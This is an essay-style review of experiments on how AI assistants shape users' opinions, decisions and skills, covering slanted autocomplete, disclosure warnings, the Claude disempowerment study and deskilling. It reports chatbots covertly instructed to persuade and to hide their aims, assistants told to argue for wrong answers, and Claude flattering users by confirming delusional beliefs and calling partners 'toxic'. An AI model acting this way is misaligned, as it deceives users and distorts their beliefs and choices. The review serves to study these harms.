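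The effect of years of use depends on how quickly the influence fades. If every eight weeks added another 0.034 standard deviations and none of it faded, the total would reach about 0.22 after a year. If 60 percent faded every month instead, roughly the loss in the first month of the 2025 experiments, the total would level off at about 0.04. The later follow-up suggests that fading slows after the first month, so the result could lie between these figures. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

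People's opinions don't fully predict what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with an AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but effects on attitudes didn't predict effects on behaviour. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested financial advice by offering people two virtual index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced choices of the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when people knew that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome.

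An AI agent that invests on its user's behalf wouldn't have to persuade her. It could buy the worse fund, and she would own that fund unless she checked and objected. She would then be like an employee whose employer has preset her pension fund, so the strong effect of pension defaults would be a better guide to the agent's influence than the weak effect of secret arguments.

An assistant can also steer people by leaving things out. Asked to compare two tax plans, it could describe both accurately but omit the cost of one. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) offers some reassurance, because ordinary informative conversations with AI models had no detectable effect on people's views, while models instructed to argue for one side did change them. But the informative conversations reflected whatever leanings the models already had, so they did not test a model that deliberately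 withheld facts. A user can disagree with a one-sided argument, but to discover a missing cost she would have to check another source.

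## Writing assistants with built-in opinions: do people notice being steered?

Email programs, phones and word processors now offer to finish people's sentences. If the suggestions favor one side of a public question, the user sees them while she is still working out what to say, and they look like possible endings to her own sentence rather than someone else's opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) called this "latent persuasion" and tested it on 1,506 Americans.

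### Writing about social media with a slanted assistant

The participants wrote at least five sentences for a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an older language model from OpenAI, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. They could accept it word by word, ask for a new one or keep typing. For half of these people, the model had hidden instructions to explain why social media was good, and for the other half, why it was bad. The software repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the suggestions matched the writer's view when the writer argued firmly for the other side. Of the full sentences the assistant suggested, 86 percent supported the intended view.

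A separate group of 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue its side. Convenience explains some of this, since the fastest writers followed the assistant most, but people who spent four to six minutes on their post still tended to favor its side. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant, so most were not just pressing a key to finish a paid task.

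The writers' opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote unaided. The effect size (*d*) was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Both are larger than the 0.12 from seven weeks of X's ranked feed and smaller than the 0.36 from one openly persuasive conversation. But Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions soon after people finished writing, and they chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views.

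### Harder topics, and warnings that failed

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues moved on to more divisive topics in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes their two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, some had an assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before they began. Compared with writing unaided, using the assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift.

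About 30 percent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions also shifted. Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations for the general effect. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, infer their opinions from what they wrote, or have the assistant's arguments freshest in mind. The third most easily explains the shift among people who accepted nothing, although the suggestions may also have influenced what they typed themselves.

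In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some wrote unaided, and others used an assistant that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* gives an example in which a writer typed "In my view" and the assistant proposed that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The opinions of people who used the assistant moved towards its side, while the opinions of those who wrote unaided did not change.

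The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, a member of both research teams, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Ordinary defaults also mostly keep working after people are told about them. It makes some sense that the later explanation failed, because people who know which way an assistant leans still can't undo its influence without knowing how far it has moved them.

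### Influence, direction and size

A user might notice that an assistant influences her, which way it pushes her, or how much it has changed her mind. She can notice one of these without noticing the others.

In the 2023 experiment, people were more likely to notice the assistant's slant when it opposed their view, but more likely to admit its influence when they agreed with it. Among those whose view it shared, 10 percent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, and 34 percent agreed that it had inspired or changed their argument. Among those whose view it opposed, 30 percent noticed the imbalance and about 20 percent thought it had affected them, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. In the later experiments, three-quarters of the people with an assistant said the same, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking.

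An assistant that pushes people further in the direction they already lean is thus the least likely to arouse suspicion. Its suggestions are also the most likely to end up in their writing, since people accepted more suggestions when they agreed with them.

Even an alert participant could not have observed the size of the effect, because the gap between 35 and 45 percent appears only when the groups are compared. If 100 people used the favourable assistant and 45 of them said social media was good, about 35 would have said so anyway, and none of the 45 could tell whether she was one of those 35. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so he can tell if his opinion later changes. He still can't be sure whether the assistant changed it or he would have reached the same view by thinking a little longer.

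### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this knowledge protects people. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies and introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign for that policy. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which named the side it would argue for, described its method and told it to hide its aim.

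Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people given no notice, 13.1 among those shown the label and 6.3 among those given the instructions. The label did not reduce this effect because it told people something they already knew. In every group, 98 or 99 percent knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

People who read the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured stiffer penalties for it, so a campaign has good reason not to disclose its instructions voluntarily. A campaign that was required to disclose them could still describe its aims misleadingly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

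A warning can reduce a chatbot's influence without naming that chatbot's aims. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some people a paragraph explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side. For most participants, a chatbot then argued against their view on housing or another political topic. Those who had read the paragraph changed their beliefs about 48 percent less than those who hadn't. The reduction in actual persuasion may have been larger, because some people who first give an extreme answer give a more moderate one when asked again, whatever they are told in between. The warning did not detectably lower people's trust in generative AI as a whole.

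Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave no detectable extra protection, perhaps because they would have worked it out from the first message or two anyway. So when a chatbot argues openly, people seem not to consider that somebody may have set it up to persuade them.

It is harder to say why a warning helped against chatbots but had no effect against writing assistants. Timing may matter, and Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside the suggestions. But Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though people read it before the conversation. A more likely reason is that people can answer a chatbot's message, and those who had read the warning did answer more. A writer who is offered half a sentence judges whether it finishes what she was saying, and may not treat it as an argument. The experiments also used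 different topics and measures, so this explanation remains a guess until someone tests the same warning on both kinds of system.

People who had read the instructions still moved by 6.3 points, even though they knew that the chatbot was trying to influence them and in which direction. Some may have accepted a good argument, while others may have tried to discount what they heard and discounted it too little. A warning doesn't help people tell these two cases apart, and it could make them resist an accurate chatbot just as much as a misleading one. Orchinik and Rand leave that question to later research.

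### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

Users who never read a warning might still grow suspicious of an assistant that repeatedly turned out to be wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions with a correct answer, mostly about physics and probability. In their first experiment, 123 students each discussed five questions with an AI. Depending on the student, the AI argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and students learned the right answer after each one. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student on a question that student had been unsure about.

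The AI changed the minds of 95 percent of the students it had always helped and 61 percent of those it had misled four times in a row. About 40 percent would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. The students took the AI's record into account, but it still influenced those it had repeatedly misled.

Without feedback, people did not learn which assistants to trust. Across the experiments, participants who never saw the right answers followed a consistently wrong assistant 48 percent of the time and a consistently right one 38 percent of the time. Among those who did see them, the figures were 21 and 67 percent. The conversations evidently contained few usable clues about whether the assistant was right.

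People also couldn't tell from the feedback why the assistant was wrong. Students who had talked to the consistently wrong one rated two explanations almost equally likely on a seven-point scale. They gave 5.7 to the AI having made errors and 5.9 to someone having instructed it to argue for wrong answers, which was the true explanation. A company whose assistant pushed users towards the company's own products could therefore expect many of them to blame bad advice on a software fault.

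The problem is even worse with political opinions, because a view on the death penalty can't be checked against a correct answer. Someone who writes about it with a slanted assistant is always in the same position as the people who got no feedback.

### Misjudging one's own gains

People can misjudge what AI does for them even when the effect is as easy to measure as time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

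The AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The misjudgment is still relevant because these programmers had done many of their tasks without AI, which gave them far more to compare than an ordinary user has, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. A programmer never does the same task twice, once with help and once without, so she has to guess how long the other way would have taken.

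In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion times by 18 percent for ten programmers from the original study and by 4 percent for 47 new ones, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because more and more programmers declined to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

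Programmers who feel faster today are therefore probably right, but how much faster they are is uncertain. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while typical estimates of how much more valuable the work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. They may have known about the earlier mistake and corrected for it, or overcorrected.

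### How many people it takes to see a small shift

Comparing groups can reveal an influence that no one in them could feel, provided the groups are large enough. Suppose a writing assistant raises support for a policy from 50 to 51 percent, about the effect of the secretly persuasive chatbot after eight weeks. A researcher randomly gives some people this assistant and others a neutral one, then asks everyone about the policy. She wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift, and no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting one that isn't there. The number of people she needs in each group is

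n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.01²

The share who would support the policy anyway is p, here 0.5, and p(1 − p) measures how much yes-or-no answers vary from person to person. The formula multiplies by 2 because chance variation affects both groups. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Their sum squared is 7.84. The shift is 0.01, which is 0.0001 when squared. So n is 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.0001, or 39,200 people in each group.

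Because the formula squares the shift, a shift ten times as large needs only a hundredth as many people. Detecting a ten-point difference takes 392 people in each group, and Jakesch and colleagues, who found one, had about 500. Detecting a half-point difference would take 156,800.

A user who asked 100 friends with the assistant and 100 friends without it about the policy could not detect a one-point shift in opinion, because chance alone would commonly produce a seven-point difference between groups of that size. A platform with 100 million users could easily detect the shift by withholding the slanted suggestions from 39,200 of them, or 0.04 percent, and asking those users and an equal number of others about the policy.

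An outside auditor could also run the experiment. At the $1.50 that Jakesch and colleagues paid each participant, 78,400 people would cost about $118,000, which a regulator could afford. If the auditor only wanted to know which way an assistant leans, she could read its suggestions without recruiting any users. If the assistant were as slanted as the one Jakesch and colleagues used, about 43 of every 50 full sentences it suggested would support the same side. She would need a standard for what a balanced set looks like, and suggestions from many accounts if the assistant adapted to each user. She still wouldn't learn how far the suggestions move anyone's opinion.

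### When everyone uses the same system

Measuring how far a slanted assistant moves opinion requires a comparison group that doesn't use it. Suppose one assistant comes with every phone and office program, and support for a policy it favors rises from 50 to 53 percent over two years. The assistant may have caused all three points or none of them, or it may have added five while other events took away two. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tracked people who wrote without an assistant. Those people's opinions didn't change, so the researchers could rule out that something in the news had caused the shift among people who used one.

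The few people who refuse to use the assistant make a poor comparison group, since they probably differ from everyone else in age, work and politics. Researchers could pay ordinary users to give it up for a while, but they would face the same problem as METR, which is that the people who depend on it most refuse. Those who agreed might also keep the opinions they had already picked up from it, as users of X did when researchers switched off their ranked feed.

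Researchers can compare rival systems instead, but this shows only the difference between them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make a program run faster, some with one AI model and some with another. Those with the better model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. This shows which model helped more, but not how long the work would have taken without either. Similarly, if two writing assistants each moved opinion five points to the left, an experiment comparing them would not detect the shift.

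A permanent control group without the assistant would be better, but its members would still read emails, reviews and articles that others had written with it. Jakesch and colleagues point out that latent persuasion can spread this way, so an experiment would miss part of the effect, as it would with ranked feeds.

The best time to make the comparison is before the system spreads. A company could introduce its assistant in randomly chosen towns a year before the others and survey people in both groups. Choosing whole towns would reduce how much the assistant's influence spreads between the groups, but the survey would need even more people because neighbours tend to think alike. Once every town has the assistant, the company can still withhold each later change from some users, but that would measure only the effect of the change, not of the slant the assistant had from the beginning.

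## What 1.5 million Claude conversations show about handing over judgment

Many chatbot users ask what to think or do, unlike the people who wrote with slanted assistants, who hadn't asked for an opinion. Users seek life advice in about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those conversations concern relationships and other personal problems. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports these figures from an internal OpenAI document that an employee shared with the *New York Times*.

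*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what happens in such conversations. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and estimates how often Claude might have distorted what people believed, valued or did.

### Disempowerment and deference

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. They use "values" to mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences.

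They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the area is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might not mislead her about the facts but pressure her, without her noticing, into believing that economic needs come before the environment. Or she might know the facts and value the forest, but lack time and let the AI draft a public comment that misstates her position. An AI that exaggerated the forest's importance could disempower a supporter of the development in the same ways.

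Under this definition, deference is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, borrowed value judgments or actions against a person's values. Children who defer to their parents are not disempowered simply by doing so, and neither are adults who choose to put themselves under another person's authority. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself either, so someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS device is not disempowered. McCord would object to a choice engine that weakened its users' judgment even if every recommendation suited them, whereas Sharma and colleagues would call those users disempowered only if the engine distorted their beliefs, values or actions.

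The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured *disempowerment potential*. They compare this to a doctor's control over a patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment, but the patient is disempowered only if the doctor acts against her interests as she sees them. To find actual disempowerment, the researchers looked for signs in the conversation, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

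They also rated four *amplifying factors*, which they expected to make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and vulnerability, such as a personal crisis.

### How Claude models rated the conversations

The researchers took a random sample of conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the transcripts. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user wanted to do harm. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7 percent of the sample.

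A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation for the three kinds of distortion and the four amplifying factors, as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking "should I send this now?" would count as mild for actions, while handing over many decisions in several parts of life would be severe. The model also summarised groups of similar conversations, and the study's descriptions of behaviour come from these summaries.

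To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus chose the same level 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". In a separate check, the screening model threw out about 12 percent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion.

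A small error rate matters a lot when counting something rare. Opus found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 percent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1 percent of the 110,233 conversations it read, about 1,100 of those 1,140 ratings would be false alarms. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate of 1 percent. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

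### How often conversations could distort judgment

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), the company's summary of the study, gives approximate rates for each level.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

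Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, and each of the other amplifying factors was severe in at most 1 in 1,200. Disempowerment potential was more common where these factors were more severe. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at the rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

The overall rates are low partly because people mostly use Claude for work. About 40 percent of conversations involved software development, where fewer than 1 percent had moderate or severe potential of any kind. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8 percent (9.5 percent in a chart in Anthropic's summary). If the same 8 percent rate applied to ChatGPT's relationship conversations, those with moderate or severe potential would make up roughly 1 in 180 of all its conversations.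 This is only an illustration, since the two chatbots and the ways of sorting topics differ.

Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, about 720, and to have acted against their values in 0.018 percent, about 270. The researchers found no cases of actually distorted value judgments, but their method could hardly have detected any. Users may never tell the chatbot that they regret a message, and they may see nothing to regret if their values have shifted, as Sunstein worries about the hero who comes to love Big Brother.

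### Messages sent word for word

Some users had Claude run their romantic correspondence. Over 50 to more than 100 exchanges, Claude told them exactly what to write, which emojis to add and how many hours to wait before sending. They sent the messages with little or no change and came straight back for the next one. Others sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and soon regretted it. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

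Regret alone doesn't prove that a message went against someone's values, because people also regret messages they wrote themselves when they get rejected. "It wasn't me" is better evidence because it is about whose message it was, regardless of the reply.

When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so through flattery and seldom by inventing facts. A user would claim to be under surveillance or on a divine mission, and Claude would answer "CONFIRMED". The user would then add to the story, and Claude would agree again. Some people ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of such beliefs, and most of those who acted expressed no regret.

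In conversations about value judgments, users asked questions such as "am I wrong?", and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side. Users rarely objected. Guyot (2026) reports in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that overly categorical advice can inflame conflicts.

Users nearly always asked for what Claude gave them. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude complying. Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do protected some of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, but it would help little here because Claude had no hidden aim to disclose.

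### How approval could train an assistant to take over

Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than average, whether the potential distortion concerned beliefs, values or actions. Users who seemed to have acted against their values gave a thumbs up much less often than average, but those who had adopted false beliefs still gave one more often than average.

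This matters because AI companies have long used human ratings in training. They build a *preference model*, which learns to predict which answers people like, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well.

As an invented example, suppose 2,000 people ask what to text a partner after an argument. For half of them, the assistant writes the message immediately, and 850 of the 1,000 approve. For the other half, it first asks what they want to say, and 800 approve. Later, 150 people in the first group and 50 in the second regret what they sent, all of whom had approved at first. That leaves 700 satisfied people in the first group and 750 in the second. A company that trained on the initial ratings would still teach its assistant to write the message immediately, and so to make people's decisions for them, even though nobody at the company wanted that. Feed O won in a similar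 way, because the company counted minutes and ignored changes in users' tastes.

The researchers tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models had this fault. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and had another model mark the disempowering ones. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering answers among those selected hardly changed as the batches grew, which suggests the model neither favoured nor penalised them much.

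So this preference model did not encourage Claude to take over or discourage it from doing so. If users keep asking for verdicts and an assistant learns to give them, such a model won't correct this. The marking was also unreliable, which could have hidden a small effect.

The evidence from users' ratings is also limited, because it compares different conversations rather than different answers to the same request. People who want a verdict may simply be easier to please. Differences between subjects, such as coding and relationships, don't explain the pattern in ratings, which was consistent across them. Companies also train their assistants on much besides ratings, including written principles. User approval is therefore a plausible cause of deference, but nobody has shown how large its effect is.

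Making assistants less flattering may not be enough to keep people from handing over their judgment. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysed an experiment in which 1,015 people used a flattering, a contradicting or a balanced chatbot for three weeks. People asked the flattering one for judgments and decisions in 5.4 percent of their messages and the contradicting one in 5.5 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for the balanced one. Perhaps people ask for more judgments and decisions from an AI that states firm views, whether or not it agrees with them.

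### Whether people are deferring more

Disempowerment potential became more common in Claude conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase continued for months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the releases alone explain it.

The mix of conversations that people rate may also have changed. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 300 are complaints about faulty code. If a better model eliminates the complaints, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5 to 7.1 percent, although no one is deferring more. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within subjects such as relationships. But even within a subject, users may have become more willing to reveal their troubles, or different people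 may have started giving feedback.

Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations, but the Claude study analyzed each conversation in isolation. Cheng and colleagues analyzed the ChatGPT or Claude histories of 52 Americans, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. They used a model to sort the participants' personal questions into requests for a verdict, such as "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?", and requests for help with thinking, such as asking how different people might see the boundary.

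The odds that a given person would ask for a verdict in any one question rose by 40 percent a year. Someone who asked for verdicts half the time at first would do so 58 percent of the time after one year and 73 percent after three. This makes it less likely that the rise in the Claude data came only from a change in who was using or rating Claude.

It is not a replication, though, because people can ask for a verdict and then ignore it. Cheng and colleagues also found no significant overall rise in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Among their 52 participants, requests for the AI to write personal messages became less common, although the cases that most concerned Anthropic involved such messages. The participants were unusual, since the researchers selected people who regularly used AI for personal matters, and most who qualified did not finish the study.

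Before seeing their results, the 52 participants ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 put their most frequent use first, and they generally underestimated how often they asked for verdicts. Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said about the right amount. Nineteen planned to ask for fewer verdicts. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Some of the mismatch may have arisen because participants interpreted the categories differently from how the model applied them, but nearly all accepted their results as accurate.

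These people had overlooked a habit that was recorded in their own words. This oversight is easier to fix than the influence of a slanted writing assistant, because a user can see how often she defers from a summary of her requests, but no record of her writing can tell her what she would have thought without the assistant.

### One company's data and users' unknown values

Anthropic employed two of the Claude study's four authors, supplied the data and made the models that rated it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that AI labs' published analyses often answer the labs' own questions. In a pilot, the company let three outside groups design studies of Claude's users, but it still collected the data itself. The findings in *Who's in Charge?* are unflattering enough that a wish to protect the product probably did not shape them much. A less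 obvious danger is that Claude models rated Claude's answers. If Anthropic's training makes a model too ready to give firm verdicts, the model rating those verdicts may fail to flag them for the same reason. The researchers have published their rating instructions, so other companies could apply them to their own chatbots.

Changing who rates the transcripts wouldn't reveal what users value. Two women could have identical transcripts and send the same apology written by Claude, one because it expresses what she feels better than anything she could write, the other although she thinks she did nothing wrong. Interviews would help, particularly if researchers asked people what mattered to them before they consulted the AI and again months later. But if Sugden is right that people don't always have settled preferences behind their choices, some users will have had no authentic judgment for Claude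 to distort.

### Whether willing deference is control

Most of these conversations don't amount to control, because users wanted Claude's verdicts and Claude wasn't following a plan for their love lives. A user who asks Claude to write a message and then sends it is in some ways like Sunstein's patient who takes the pills her cardiologist prescribes.

Unlike the patient, who knows she is following her doctor, most of Cheng and colleagues' participants had misjudged how they used AI. Someone who asks an AI for help with one text message hasn't agreed to let it run the relationship, even if repeated requests lead to that. Vulnerability also makes consent less reliable. One participant reported tending to let AI make decisions under stress, but going back to working things out alone when life returned to normal. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), based on about 2,000 Claude users, found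 that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. That link could run either way, since people who are doing well may find it easier to use AI deliberately.

Willing deference also gives the provider a means of control, even if the provider never uses it. Suppose a million people send whatever their assistant drafts after an argument. If the company made the drafts a little colder, it would change how those arguments went without having to persuade anyone. The obstacles that limited the secretly persuasive chatbot don't apply when users ask an assistant what to do and then do it.

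Anthropic wants users to learn to recognise when they are handing over judgment. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches the goals of an existing AI literacy course to the three kinds of distortion, though its author acknowledges making the match after reading the Claude study. The course fits the amplifying factors less well because it deals with mistakes people make with AI, not with their emotional ties to it. It may therefore help people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis least.

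Companies could also change how their assistants answer. Cheng and colleagues found that telling models to consider a user's long-term goals did not reduce verdicts enough. They also asked their 52 participants how they would like an AI to respond to personal questions. Six leaned towards being told what to do, 22 towards help in reaching their own conclusions, and 24 wanted an equal balance. An assistant that never gave verdicts would override the wishes of many of these people for their own good. Assistants could instead ask users which kind of help they want, and ask again from time to time in case their habits have drifted from their answers.

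## When AI help is withdrawn: lost skills, attachment and the cost of leaving

The most direct way to find out how well people would manage without an AI is to take it away and compare them with people who never had it. Records of what people ask a chatbot can't show this. If both groups do equally well, the first relied on the AI without coming to depend on it. If those who lost the AI do worse, or badly miss it, leaving is hard for them, and whoever controls the AI has some power over them.

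### Pupils who lost ChatGPT for the test

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared pupils who practised maths with and without AI at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with ChatGPT, some with a version set up as a tutor that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. All then took a test without help.

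KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 percent more practice problems than pupils without AI but scored 17 percent lower on the test. Pupils with the tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems than those without AI and did as well on the test. If pupils without AI had solved 30 of 100 practice problems and scored 50 on the test, those with ordinary ChatGPT would have solved about 44 and scored about 42, and those with the tutor would have solved about 68 and scored 50.

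Bastani and colleagues think pupils used ordinary ChatGPT as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton adds that pupils who had AI help, even high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. Such pupils would see little reason to practise alone before an exam.

The pupils were studying new material, so they failed to gain a skill rather than losing one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* tested adults on fractions, which most of them had learned years before. In its second experiment, some of the 585 participants had an AI assistant for 11 problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for people who had worked alone. The first experiment found a larger gap, 57 percent against 74 percent. But people with AI could pass its entry requirement by copying answers, so it may have dropped more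 weak participants from the group without AI.

People are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes, so missed practice and less willingness to try are likelier explanations. Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the last problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. But participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain this gap.

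Using AI can also leave people better off after they lose access to it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. Those with AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them.

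The wider evidence is mixed but gives reason for caution. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people did better with generative AI but had no advantage, or did worse, once they lost it. Outside experiments, students also seem to practise less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) used records from the maths program ALEKS to study word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot. The time college students spent on these problems fell by 26.9 percent in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

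### Endoscopists working without AI

Endoscopists use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a 2025 study in a *Lancet* journal that compared doctors' unaided detection rates before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. Nineteen endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before, but in only 22.4 percent of those they did without AI in the three months after. Each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so this looks like the loss of an established skill.

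The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients before and after differed. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, which should have raised the detection rate. But the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and Zhou notes that it is unclear how all the later patients came to be examined without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal changes or a longer trend could explain the fall. The researchers later called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply printed beside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

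A later trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
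| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI, but their later rate was not reliably different from their first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

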